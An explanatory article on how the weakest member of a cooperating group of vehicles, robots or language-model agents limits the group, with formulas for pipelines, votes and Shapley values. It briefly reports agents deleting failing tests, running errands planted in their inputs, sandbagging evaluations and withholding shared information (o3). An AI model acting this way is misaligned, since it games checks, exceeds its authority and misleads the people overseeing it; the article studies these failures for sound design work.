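# Weakest-link constraints in mixed-capability groups of cooperating AI agents

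## How one member can limit a whole group

The least able or least trustworthy member of a group of cooperating AI agents sometimes determines how well, or how safely, the whole group can work. For example, suppose a loaded truck in a line of automated vehicles follows a car at motorway speed, only a few metres behind. The truck weighs 20 tonnes and can slow by at most 5 metres per second every second, while the 2.5-tonne car can brake at twice that rate. *Provably Correct Safety Protocol for Cooperative Platooning* (Mair and Althoff, 2023) uses these values in its simulations. The truck's braking limit is realistic. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, requires most new heavy truck tractors to stop within 250 feet from 60 miles per hour at full load, which works out at an average deceleration slightly below that limit.

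If a car brakes as hard as it can, it stops in about half the distance that a truck following it needs. The truck hits the car unless the gap was large enough to absorb the difference. The truck's brakes therefore determine the smallest safe gap and much of the benefit of driving in a close line, which is lower air drag and more traffic on the same road. Better brakes on the car would make things worse, because the car would stop even shorter and the truck would have to stay further back. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) reports that differences in braking ability and tyre grip set the lower limit on spacing on real roads, though the study had too few test vehicles to measure the effect itself.

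### What makes a member the weakest

A member is one agent in a cooperating group, such as a vehicle, a robot or a program that runs on a language model. Its capability is how well it can do its part of the task when it tries. Its alignment is how far it pursues the goals and respects the limits that its designers and users intend. The truck falls short in capability but not in alignment, because it brakes when it should and as hard as it can.

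The weakest member is the one whose shortfall limits the group most on a given task, not necessarily the one with the lowest general ability. A truck in a line of self-driving vehicles may have the best sensors and driving software and still be the weakest member, because the gap between vehicles depends on their brakes. The safety calculation in *Trajectories and Platoon-forming Algorithm for Intersections with Heterogeneous Autonomous Traffic* (2023) shows that a car following the truck needs no extra room for the difference in braking. One could therefore sort the whole line from the weakest brakes to the strongest, but *Safely Optimizing Highway Traffic* (2016) points out that the vehicle with the worst brakes then leads and has to cope with every emergency on the road ahead. The truck's weak brakes would then matter when it had to stop for an obstacle, rather than when it followed another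 vehicle.

A group has a weakest-link constraint when its weakest member limits the group's result and improving the other members cannot raise that limit. Many groups have no such constraint. If ten robots search a building for a gas leak and any one of them can report it, a slow robot slightly reduces the group's coverage, and faster motors on the other nine still shorten the search. Whether a group has the constraint depends on how the task combines the members' contributions. The psychologist Ivan Steiner's classification of group tasks is the usual starting point for analyzing this.

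### Platoons, swarms and groups of language models

A platoon is a line of vehicles that drive close together and coordinate their speed by radio. They share a lane, a speed and the consequences of any collision. Each vehicle sets its speed using its own sensors and messages from the others, and the content of those messages depends on the design. *Heterogeneous CACC Coexistence* (Ghiro, Franceschini and colleagues, 2025) compares three controllers. In the first, a vehicle receives the intended acceleration of the vehicle just ahead, so it can react before that vehicle's engine or brakes have taken full effect. The second adds data from the leader, and the third also uses data from the vehicle behind. In Mair and Althoff's scheme, each vehicle also sends its braking limit to the one behind. If a vehicle can no longer avoid a crash, it sends the predicted crash position back down the line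 so that the rest can stop short of it.

A robot swarm is a group of many robots, usually simple ones, that coordinate without a central controller. Each robot acts on its own sensor readings and on short messages from nearby robots. The robots work in the same space on a joint task, such as covering an area, moving a heavy object or choosing the best of several sites. They exchange positions, measurements and votes, and they also affect each other physically. A stalled robot blocks a corridor, and a robot that stops pushing leaves its share of the load to the others. Since each robot hears only from its neighbours, a false reading can pass through several robots before it reaches one with the evidence to contradict it.

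In the remaining kind of group, the members are programs. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text, including computer code, in reply to a request. A language-model agent is a language model with the means to act. Willison (2025), in *Agents*, cites the writer Chip Huyen's definition of an agent as a system that plans an approach and then runs tools in a loop until it achieves a goal. Some tools, such as a web search, only gather information, while others, such as a command that changes a file, let the agent affect the world. A coding agent might read a bug report, edit the program, run the tests, read the failures and edit again.

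Agents that share a job may all run on the same model or on different ones. They often share files too, and nearly everything that passes between them is text, such as instructions, drafts, code, criticism and votes, so an agent can be weak at reading as well as at writing. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe how a weak agent that receives a long chain of reasoning from a strong one may ignore parts of it, oversimplify it or misread it, and so fail to benefit from good advice. Designers still mix models on purpose. Mixed groups gain from specialisation, according to *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of cooperating language-model agents, and a model that is weaker overall may well be the best in its group at one part of the job.

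Many of these groups are pipelines, in which each agent works on the output of the one before. Willison, in *building effective agents*, gives a minimal example in which one step generates a document and the next translates it. If the document contains a wrong drug dose, even a flawless translation will repeat the error. Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weak-Link Optimization for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Collaboration* that the damage can grow in a longer chain, because every later agent builds on the faulty output. Wang and colleagues give the example of a factory where different agents run successive stages of production. A weak agent at materials inspection or fault diagnosis lowers the efficiency of the line and the quality of the finished product.

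### Throttling, exclusion and compensation

A group with a weak member can hold everyone to that member's level, leave the member out, or make up for it.

Throttling means holding the stronger members to a level that the weakest member can match. Ghiro and colleagues remark that research on platoons usually handles unequal vehicles this way, even making a sports car behave like a heavy truck. For braking, all vehicles in a platoon agree on a common limit, a maximum deceleration that none of them will exceed. Once the car brakes no harder than the truck can, the truck may follow closely again, but the car needs a longer distance to stop for anything in front of it.

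Exclusion means removing a member from the group or ignoring what it contributes. Mair and Althoff simulate a platoon of three trucks and two cars in which the truck with the weakest brakes changes lane and leaves. The other four vehicles then settle on a stronger common braking limit. The departing truck is still on the road but no longer benefits from driving in close formation, so part of the disadvantage has moved outside the group. Exclusion affects the excluded member less when contributions are messages. For example, a swarm can ignore one robot's vote while the robot carries on with its other work.

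Compensation means using extra effort, checking or spare members to make up for a weak member that stays in the group. Bian and colleagues designed a method for groups of language-model agents that first predicts which agent is weakest on the kind of task at hand. It then divides a fixed number of extra attempts among the agents, giving the weakest the largest share. Agents take earlier attempts into account when making new ones, and a vote selects among the results. No agent has to slow down or leave, but the extra attempts require more computing, which is wasted if the method predicts the wrong agent.

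The responses can also be combined. A platoon operator might choose a common braking limit that suits most trucks and turn away any vehicle that cannot reach it.

### Limiting the result or changing the other members

The truck at the start doesn't affect how well the car drives, and the loss appears only in the gap. Some weak members do more damage because they limit the joint result and also change how the other members behave. This second effect is called spread.

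When a group of agents debates a question before voting, one agent that argues fluently for a wrong answer may persuade the others. Bian and colleagues count this among the known weaknesses of debate. Similarly, if one coding agent deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault, other agents with access to its work might begin to do the same. In a platoon of vehicles, one that speeds up and slows down erratically causes those behind it to do so too, and if the platoon is badly tuned, the swings in speed grow from one vehicle to the next.

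To tell whether a weak member only limits the group's result or its weakness also spreads, one can compare how well each other member does its own part with the weak member present and with it absent. The translator in the pipeline does its part equally well whether the document is right or wrong, so the wrong dose limits the result without spreading in this sense, even though the error travels down the chain. A debating agent that drops a correct answer has done its own part worse, which counts as spread. The test is harder to apply when a later agent was supposed to check the work. A reviewing agent that passes a faulty draft because of its confident wording has received bad material, but it has also reviewed badly.

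When a weak member only limits the group, its effect depends on how weak it is and how heavily the task relies on it. If its influence also spreads to other members, it also matters which of them receive its output, and removing it may come too late if they have already adopted its answer or habits. Extra attempts are a sensible remedy for an agent that merely makes mistakes, but they may give a misleading agent more chances to mislead.

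Testing agents one at a time will not reveal how a fault spreads between them. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which includes guidance on managing the risks of AI agents, treats coordination failures, feedback loops and cascades as a separate class from the failure of any single agent. It recommends testing for behaviour that emerges when agents interact, even if each agent has passed its own safety evaluation. It also collects measures that designers can use to contain a fault where it starts, such as capping in advance how far one failure may reach or keeping the working contexts of different agents apart.

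### Members that cannot and members that will not

A member may fall short because it is incapable of doing its part or because it is misaligned. A misaligned agent may pursue some other goal, or it may do its job and then exceed its authority.

Overstepping is easy to miss because the work itself looks good. *No More, No Less* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer by typed commands, planting instructions in the material they read during a task. Some of these instructions are hints that help with the task. Others are errands the user never asked for, such as saving the operating system's kernel version to a file. An agent can complete the task perfectly and also run the errand, which shows high capability but imperfect alignment. The study found that the two were only weakly related, so a capability score is a poor guide to alignment.

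A group's least capable member may not be its least aligned, and its most capable member may be. Greater skill fixes the problem of an incapable member, but it makes a misaligned member more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. An incapable member also tends to fail in tests much as it does in use, and the group can often compensate by giving it easier work or getting a second opinion. A misaligned member may behave well in tests and differently afterwards. It may even perform below its real ability during an evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging.

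The three responses also mean something different for alignment. Throttling then means giving the whole group only as much access, for example to files, money or machinery, as its least trustworthy member can be trusted with, rather than lowering every agent's conduct to that of the worst one.

Either kind of shortfall can cause either kind of damage. An agent that is honestly mistaken can win a debate and spread its error to other members, while an agent that skips the tedious half of its checks may leave a gap in the result without changing any other member's behaviour.

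The cause of a member's failure is often not visible from outside. A robot that reports the wrong position may have a broken sensor, or somebody may have tampered with it. Engineers can allow for both by designing for a Byzantine member, one that may behave arbitrarily, including sending false reports, through fault or intent. Such a design has to withstand the most damaging false report as well as the most likely one, which usually requires more spare members or more cross-checking. Somebody still has to find the cause before returning the robot to work, because replacing the sensor would not prevent further tampering.

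## Working out whether the weakest member sets the result

If a task adds up what the members of a group produce, a weak member reduces the total only by its shortfall, but if every member has to succeed, one failure can make the whole group fail. A designer can often work out how a task combines contributions, and quantify this, before running any agents.

### Steiner's task types

In 1972 Steiner classified group tasks partly by how the group's performance depends on that of its members. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, describe the three types researchers have studied most. In an additive task, the group's performance is the sum of its members' performances, as when several people pull on a load. In a disjunctive task, the group has to settle on one proposal, such as a solution to a problem, so it can do as well as its best member. In a conjunctive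 task, every member has to succeed. For example, roped climbers get past an overhang as a group only if each of them does, and they move at the pace of the slowest.

Adding members raises the potential of an additive group. It also raises the potential of a disjunctive group, but each new member adds less than the last. If each member has an even chance of solving a problem, a third member raises the chance that somebody solves it from 75 to 87.5 per cent, while a twenty-first adds almost nothing. In a conjunctive task, extra members lower the group's potential because a larger group is more likely to contain a very weak member.

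Potential here means what a group would achieve if it combined its members' individual work without loss. Real groups often fall short of it. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe a 1954 experiment in which Torrance gave a problem to three-man US Air Force crews. Crews failed to choose the right answer in one case out of ten when the pilot, who had the highest status, had already found it, and in a third of cases when the gunner, who had the lowest, had found it. A disjunctive group therefore needs a way to recognise a good proposal. Tests can check a coding agent's work, but nothing comparable exists for a legal opinion, and a group without such a check usually votes.

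In a conjunctive task, a group that can divide the work can sometimes do better than its weakest member could alone. In a climbing party, for example, the best climber can go ahead, fix ropes and help the others over the hard passages.

### Formulas for combining contributions

Suppose three members have success rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, and their failures are independent, meaning that one member's failure doesn't change the chance of another's. The table shows the group's result under five rules, before and after a ten-point improvement to either the weak member or one of the strong ones. In the row for the minimum, the numbers are levels of ability, such as speeds. In the row for the sum, the result is the average number of parts that the group completes.

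| Rule | Formula | Result | Weak member raised to 0.7 | One strong member raised to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lowest level sets the result | min(p₁, p₂, p₃) | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.600 |
| Every member must succeed | p₁p₂p₃ | 0.486 | 0.567 | 0.540 |
| Contributions add up | p₁ + p₂ + p₃ | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| The majority decides | p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ | 0.918 | 0.936 | 0.960 |
| One success is enough | 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) | 0.996 | 0.997 | 1.000 |

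Under the minimum rule, improving a strong member achieves nothing. A platoon's common braking limit works this way. When members have different owners, the rule also gives each owner little reason to do better than the worst member, a problem economists study as the minimum-effort game. Under the product rule, improving a strong member helps, but the weakest link still limits the group because the result cannot rise above 0.6 while the weak member stays at 0.6.

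The other three rules produce no weakest-link constraint. When contributions add up, a ten-point improvement raises the result by the same amount whichever member receives it. When the majority decides or one success is enough, this group gains more from adding ten points to a strong member than to the weak one, so a designer who always improves the weakest member first would be working on the wrong member.

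The minimum rule also applies to finish time, in another form. If a group has to wait for everyone, its finish time is the longest of its members' times. How much a slow member delays the group depends on how the group divides the work. Suppose three agents have to check 30 files, and two of them need one minute per file while the third needs two. With ten files each, they take 20 minutes, whereas the two fast agents would need only 15 without the slow one. If each agent instead takes a new file whenever it is free, the fast agents check 12 each, the slow one checks 6, and the group finishes in 12 minutes, which is 3 minutes faster than the fast agents could manage alone.

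Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, measured how far the slowest agent lagged in teams of up to five language-model agents working on programming tasks. When the researchers fixed each agent's share in advance, the slowest agent in a round typically finished 2.64 seconds behind the average. When agents chose their own work, the gap fell to 1.42 seconds. But the teams that chose their own work were slower overall, with a median speed 0.88 times that of a single agent, compared with 1.36 times for teams with fixed shares, because agents overwrote one another's files and spent rounds talking without finishing anything. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, so the slowest one was probably slow by chance rather than permanently weak.

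Slowness can also come from the task itself. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, gives the greatest possible speedup from s workers as 1/((1 − p) + p/s), where p is the share of the work that they can do at the same time. If half the work must be done in sequence, no number of agents can more than double the speed. Mieczkowski and colleagues found that this law also gave a reasonable upper bound on speedup for their teams. Checking how much of the job the others could have done in the meantime helps show whether a slow member is to blame.

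### A pipeline with one weak stage

Consider a pipeline of four agents that do their stages correctly 99, 98, 97 and 80 per cent of the time. Each gets one attempt, since retries would change the rates, and no later agent repairs an earlier mistake. If failures are independent, the whole job comes out right with probability

0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.80 = 0.753.

Making only the last agent perfect would raise the group's result to 0.941, while making the first three perfect instead would raise it to only 0.80.

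A percentage point of improvement adds only modestly more to the final result at the weakest stage than at the best. A gain at one stage is multiplied by the other stages' rates, so one point adds 0.94 of a point at the weakest stage and 0.76 at the best. The weakest stage matters so much because it has 20 points left to gain, while the best has one. If the weak agent cannot be improved further, or if improving it is much more expensive, working on the other stages may be the better choice until they are nearly perfect.

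A pipeline can also perform badly without a weak member. Twenty stages that each succeed 99 per cent of the time will all succeed only 81.8 per cent of the time, hardly better than one agent at 80 per cent. Replacing any single agent would add less than one percentage point, so the sensible repair is to shorten the chain or improve every stage.

The independence assumption matters little in the four-stage case, because the result lies between 0.74 and 0.80 however the agents' failures overlap. The job cannot succeed more often than its weakest stage, so the result is at most 0.80, which happens if the other agents fail only on jobs where the weak one also fails. The result is lowest if no two agents ever fail on the same job, since the failure rates then add up to 26 per cent and the result is 0.74.

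### Kremer's O-ring production function

The economist Michael Kremer used the same product to explain how firms sort their workers. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because one kind of component, its O-ring seals, malfunctioned in the cold. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, writes a firm's expected output as

E(y) = k^α × (q₁q₂…qₙ) × nB.

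Here n is the number of tasks, k is capital, α sets how strongly capital raises output, and B is output per worker, with one unit of capital, if every task goes perfectly. Each worker's skill q is the average share of the product's full value that remains after that worker's task. A worker with a q of 0.95 may ruin one product in twenty or reduce the value of every product by 5 per cent, so the formula also covers pipelines in which quality declines gradually. Halving q in two tasks cuts output by 75 per cent, regardless of the other workers' skill.

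Kremer assumes that two mediocre workers cannot replace one good one at a task. Raising one worker's skill is then worth more when the worker's colleagues are skilled too, because they make fewer mistakes that would waste the improvement. Firms with good workers therefore bid the most for other good workers, and workers of similar skill end up working together.

The same arithmetic applies when a designer has four agents, two with a success rate of 0.9 and two with 0.6, to staff two pipelines of two stages each. Pairing equal agents gives the pipelines success rates of 0.81 and 0.36, or 1.17 good results on average when each runs one job. Mixed pairs give both pipelines a rate of 0.54, or 1.08 good results. Pairing equal agents therefore produces more good results overall, but one pipeline fails most of the time. If each pipeline serves a different hospital, the designer may well choose mixed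 pairs despite the smaller total.

The advice reverses when one member serves as a backup for another. Kremer gives the example of two people assigned to fly an aircraft, one of them in reserve in case the other fails. Only one of them has to succeed, so it is best to pair the strongest with the weakest. With the same four agents, each mixed pair succeeds 96 per cent of the time, which gives 1.92 expected successes in total. The matched pairs succeed 99 and 84 per cent of the time, which gives 1.83.

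The order in which agents work can also matter. Kremer shows that when workers can spot a ruined item and stop working on it, the best workers belong at the end, where a mistake destroys the most accumulated value. Suppose one agent succeeds 60% of the time and another 90%, either can do either of two stages, and each attempt uses one unit of computing. With the weak agent first, 100 jobs use 160 units, because only 60 of them reach the second stage. With the strong agent first, they use 190. Both orders produce 54 good results. If nobody notices a fault until the end, both orders use 200 units.

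### Majority votes with unequal members

Voting suits tasks where one member's correct answer would be enough, but the group has no way to tell which answer is correct. The calculations below assume that members vote without debating first, that each question has two possible answers and, for now, that errors are independent.

If three members make independent errors and are right 90, 90 and 60 per cent of the time, their majority vote is right 91.8 per cent of the time, which is better than the best of them alone. With accuracies of 90, 60 and 60 per cent, the vote is right only 79.2 per cent of the time, because the two weak members are both wrong 16 per cent of the time and then outvote the strong one even when it is right.

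The right comparison for a mixed group is its best member working alone, because the group may easily beat its weaker members and still do worse than its strongest. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) reports this for pairs of language models. Letting a stronger helper override some of a small model's answers improved on the small model's results at some settings, but the pair never matched the helper alone.

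Adding a third voter to two at 0.9 shows when a weak member earns its place. The two strong members agree on the right answer 81 per cent of the time and on the wrong one 1 per cent of the time, and the newcomer cannot change either outcome. They disagree on the remaining 18 per cent, where the newcomer decides. If its success rate is c, the group's is

0.81 + 0.18c,

which exceeds 0.9 whenever c is above 0.5. A member that barely beats a coin toss therefore helps, though at 0.6 the gain is only 1.8 points. The threshold is the same for any two equally good partners, whatever their level.

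The accuracy a newcomer needs rises steeply when the existing members are unequal. If they are at 0.9 and 0.6, the newcomer must be above 0.857 for a majority vote of the three to outperform the best member alone. If a member at 0.9 takes on two equally accurate partners, both must be above 0.75. Whether a voter does harm depends on how often it helps overrule a better one, not on its weakness alone.

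### Weighted votes

A group can avoid that harm by giving better members more weight. For independent errors and two possible answers, the best weight for a member with success rate p is the logarithm of its odds of being right, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.20 for a member at 0.9 and 0.41 for one at 0.6. In the group of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the strong member outweighs the other two together, so the vote follows it and the result returns to 0.9. In the group of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the weak member still decides when the strong ones split, so the result stays at 0.918. These weights also explain the threshold of 0.75, because a member at 0.75 has exactly half the weight of one at 0.9.

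Good weights keep weak members from lowering the group's accuracy, but those members still add little. Six members with an accuracy of 0.6 can outvote one with an accuracy of 0.9 only when all six agree, so adding them raises the group's accuracy from 0.900 to just 0.901. Under a plain majority vote, the same seven members would reach 0.793.

With two possible answers, a member that is right exactly half the time gets zero weight, because its vote gives no information about the answer. A member that is right less often gets a negative weight, since its vote is more useful if the group counts it against the answer the member chose. With more than two possible answers, the break-even point is lower. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, use the weight ln(pm/(1 − p)), where p is the member's accuracy and m is the number of wrong answers available. On a question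 with four options, a member that is right 40 per cent of the time should get a positive weight, provided that its errors are spread evenly across the other three.

Weighting votes helps mainly when members differ in accuracy. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) proves that, for independent judges not far from chance, the advantage of log-odds weights over equal weights grows with the variance of the judges' accuracy. The advantage is measured by how fast a bound on the error shrinks. But the accuracies are hard to know, and a group that misjudges them can do worse than one that ignores the weak member. In a simulation with 24 pooled votes, *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) found that giving a weaker model 18 of the votes hurt at every level of accuracy tested, while giving it one vote changed almost nothing.

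Rozza and colleagues show that a group can sometimes learn the weights without an answer key, from which members agree with each other. They tested nine small language models on 1,560 questions. Their method counted how often each model gave each answer over repeated tries and weighted the models by estimated reliability. It reached 76.9 per cent accuracy, about 14 points above a plain majority vote but only 2 points above the best single model. When the best model was also allowed repeated tries on the mathematics questions, the lead shrank to 1.6 points, and the margin of error extended down to zero.

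### Members that make the same mistakes

Shared errors barely changed the result of the four-stage pipeline, but they can make a majority vote much less accurate. Three members that each answer six out of ten questions correctly make twelve errors between them. If all three fail on the same four questions, the vote is no better than any one of them. If exactly two members are wrong on each of six questions, the majority is wrong six times, which is worse than any single member. According to the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a majority vote can err more often than its average member, but never more than twice as often.

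Language models share many of their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, whereas random choices would match 33 per cent of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Choosing several strong models from different companies therefore protects less against shared errors than it seems to.

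In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models whose accuracy ranged from 57.7 to 90.5 per cent. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98 per cent of the time. The actual vote was right 84.3 per cent of the time, well below the best model, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude that no way of combining the answers can recover this knowledge without an answer key, but their result for plain majority voting does not establish that. Rozza and colleagues' weighted vote narrowly beat the best member on a different set of questions.

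Shared errors also change the test for a third voter. It still decides the result only when the two strong members disagree, so to help the group it must be right more than half the time on those questions, which are likely to be harder than average. If a third voter with an overall accuracy of 0.6 is right on only 40 per cent of them, the group's accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.882. A designer should therefore measure a candidate on the questions that divide the existing members, because its overall score can overstate or understate its accuracy on them.

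Extra members eventually stop helping. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate the error that remains in an unlimited group of equally accurate members, even with the best possible way of combining their answers:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a)/√ρ),

where a is each member's accuracy, ρ is the correlation between the hidden factors behind their errors, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At an accuracy of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.5, the group still errs on about 12 per cent of questions. Turkmen and colleagues also prove that, with independent errors, the best group of a given size consists of the most accurate members. With shared errors this no longer holds, and a less accurate member that fails on different questions may contribute more.

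*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) fitted weights to combine probability estimates from 15 language models. The size of a model's weight rose with the independence of its errors (a rank correlation of 0.48) and was almost uncorrelated with its accuracy (−0.08). Nine models received negative weights, which cancelled errors they shared with other models. A negative weight in such a fit does not show that a model is worse than chance.

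### Choosing the rule for a real task

A designer can usually identify the rule with a few questions:

1. If one member contributes nothing, does the group still get a usable result? If it does not, the task follows the minimum or the product.
2. Does a shortfall set a level that everyone has to keep to, or does it make failure more likely? A braking limit or a walking speed sets a level, which gives the minimum. An error rate gives the product.
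3. If one good contribution would be enough, can anything reliably pick it out? With a dependable test, one success is enough. Without one, the group has to vote or trust a judge, and weak members can then do harm.
4. Can work move from one member to another while the job is running? If it can, speeds roughly add up. If it cannot, everyone waits for the slowest.
5. Do members fail on the same cases? The answer matters little for a short pipeline, but it can decide whether a vote or a spare member is worth having.

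A small trial can check the answer by replacing one of the good members with a better one and leaving the weak member unchanged. If the result does not change at all, the weakest member probably sets it.

Most real tasks need more than one scoring rule. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) describes a team's reward using an inner rule that combines the agents' efforts on each task and an outer rule that combines the task scores. If the inner rule takes the largest effort and the outer rule takes the lowest score, two equally able agents that each split their time evenly between two tasks score one half, while two that specialise in different tasks score one. If the inner rule took the smallest effort instead, the specialists would score zero, because one agent would be putting no effort into each task.

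The same scheme applies when agents differ in ability. Suppose two floors each have a gas leak, and two robots search each floor. Two of the four robots are strong and find the leak on their floor with probability 0.9, while the other two are weak and find it with probability 0.6, all independently. Only one robot per floor has to succeed, but the team needs to find both leaks. It does so 92 per cent of the time with one strong and one weak robot on each floor, and 83 per cent of the time with both strong robots on one floor and both weak robots on the other. A weak robot therefore lowers the team's chance of success most when no strong robot shares its floor.

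Economists combine weak-link effects with other rules in models of whole economies. In *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, Jones models Kremer's O-ring jobs alongside a sector where two mediocre workers are equivalent to one excellent worker. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* combines weak links among the inputs to production with consumers who can switch to the best products.

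Experiments with people also give reason not to rely on a single label. *The Task Space* tested 1,231 participants on 20 tasks, alone and in groups of three or six. Groups beat an average member on 19 tasks but beat the best member on only five. A widely used set of task types predicted the size of the groups' advantage no better than ignoring the task, while a model with 24 separate task features did clearly better. The features that mattered most were whether a task had a demonstrably correct answer and how much creative thinking it needed. The 24 features did not include Steiner's distinction between conjunctive and disjunctive tasks, so the study does not test the formulas above.

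The rule can differ between two results of the same job. Suppose three agents with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 take a majority vote on a question about a confidential file, and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it. Using all three instead of one strong agent raises accuracy from 0.9 to 0.918, but it lowers the chance that the file stays secret from 99 to 97 per cent, because a leak by any one of them exposes it.

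## Finding the weakest member

To find the weakest member, a designer has to look at the group's results as well as the members' own scores. The designer can start by testing each member alone, which takes the least effort. Removing or replacing a member measures its effect on the group more directly. After a failed job, the designer may be able to tell from the record of the run which member was responsible.

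### Testing members alone

A solo test measures how often an agent succeeds at a set of tasks on its own. It works well when the tasks closely resemble the agent's job in the group, as they can for a translation stage that always receives a finished document. The success rates can then be used directly in the formulas above.

Short tests give only a rough estimate of an agent's ability. An agent that passes 18 of 20 tasks scores 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 68 to 99 per cent. Chance alone can make one member look weak. If ten agents all have a true success rate of 90 per cent and each attempts 20 tasks, there is a 76 per cent chance that at least one scores 80 per cent or less. Replacing that agent would not improve the group. The designer can guard against this mistake by testing the lowest scorer again on new tasks, where an agent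 that was just unlucky will probably do better.

A longer test doesn't help if it leaves out something that group work requires, such as answering other members' requests. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested eight language models from 2025, each in a group of ten copies of itself. The agents started with different pieces of information, 100 in all, and each agent always had two tasks that required four pieces apiece. A public directory listed who held each piece. Over 20 rounds, agents could request pieces, send copies and submit finished tasks. An agent neither lost nor earned anything by sending a piece, but every agent was instructed to maximise the group's total revenue.

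A simple program that always asked, shared and submitted immediately completed 204 tasks. The table gives each model's result as a percentage of that total. In the last two columns, a program either made the requests, leaving the agents mainly to share, or did the sharing, leaving them only to ask and submit.

| Model | Agents do everything | Program makes the requests | Program does the sharing |
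|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

Yadav and colleagues measured general capability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on models' answers. The ratings had almost no correlation with the groups' results (r = 0.16, p = 0.71). With only eight models, the true correlation could still lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.8, so capability may still matter. But a capable model can work badly in a group, as groups of o3 completed only a third as many tasks as groups of the weaker o3-mini.

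o3 reached 95 per cent of the maximum when a program did the sharing, so a test of only asking and submitting would have rated it highly. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 withheld information. Its private notes support this conclusion, since 39 per cent contained explicit language about withholding or bargaining, compared with none of Gemini-2.5-Pro's. A bonus for each piece of information shared, worth a tenth as much as a task, nearly tripled o3's output, but only to about half the maximum.

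The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. The model answered 95 per cent of requests when the agents did everything, but its output fell by two thirds when a program made the requests. Unwillingness to share would not explain why better requests reduced its output, so the program may have sent more requests than the model could handle.

All ten agents in each group ran on the same model, so these results don't show how one o3 agent would affect nine agents running on another model. A designer would have to change one member of a mixed group to find out.

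### Removing or replacing one member

In a leave-one-out test, the group does the same tasks with and without one member, and the difference in performance is that member's contribution. If the group does better without the member, the member is harming the group's performance.

A pipeline produces nothing when a stage is missing, so the designer tests a member by replacing it rather than removing it. In the four-stage pipeline above, replacing the agent at 80 per cent with one at 99 per cent would raise the job's success rate from 0.753 to 0.932. Trying a better agent at each stage in turn shows where an improvement would help most.

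Leave-one-out tests can mislead when members do the same work. If two good robots search the same floor for a gas leak, removing either one has little effect, so both look dispensable, but removing both leaves the floor unsearched.

The opposite can happen in a vote. In the earlier group, A is right 90 per cent of the time, B and C are each right 60 per cent of the time, and the majority vote is right 79.2 per cent of the time. Removing B lowers the group's accuracy to 75 per cent, because A and C often disagree and have to toss a coin. B therefore seems to add 4.2 points, and so does C, but removing both would raise accuracy to 90 per cent, because A would decide alone.

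Small differences also take many runs to detect. Each version of the group would have to answer about 1,570 separate questions to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting those 4.2 points at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Giving both versions the same questions usually reduces that number.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, takes account of every smaller group that a member could join. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) describes the idea as how much value an agent adds to all the teams it could be part of. For a group N of n members, member i's Shapley value is

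φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every group S that leaves out i, |S| is the number of members in S, and v(S) is the result that S achieves. This is the same as letting the members join one by one, noting how much the result changes when i joins, and averaging over all possible orders.

The table gives the accuracy of every group that A, B and C could form, with ties settled by a coin toss. The last column shows what happens if B and C only guess.

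| Group | B and C right 60% of the time | B and C right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (coin toss) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| A | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| B or C alone | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| A with B, or A with C | 0.750 | 0.700 |
| B and C | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| A, B and C | 0.792 | 0.700 |

Three members can join in six orders. When B and C are right 60 per cent of the time, B comes first in two of the orders and adds 0.1. In one order B joins A and lowers accuracy by 0.15, and in another B joins C and changes nothing. In the last two B joins both and adds 0.042. B's Shapley value is therefore

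(2 × 0.1 − 0.15 + 0 + 2 × 0.042) / 6 = 0.022.

C has the same value, and A's is 0.247. Apart from rounding, the three values add up to 0.292, the whole group's advantage over a coin toss.

B's Shapley value is positive even though A does better without B. The table of results is more useful for choosing the best group, because Shapley values only divide the credit for a group's result.

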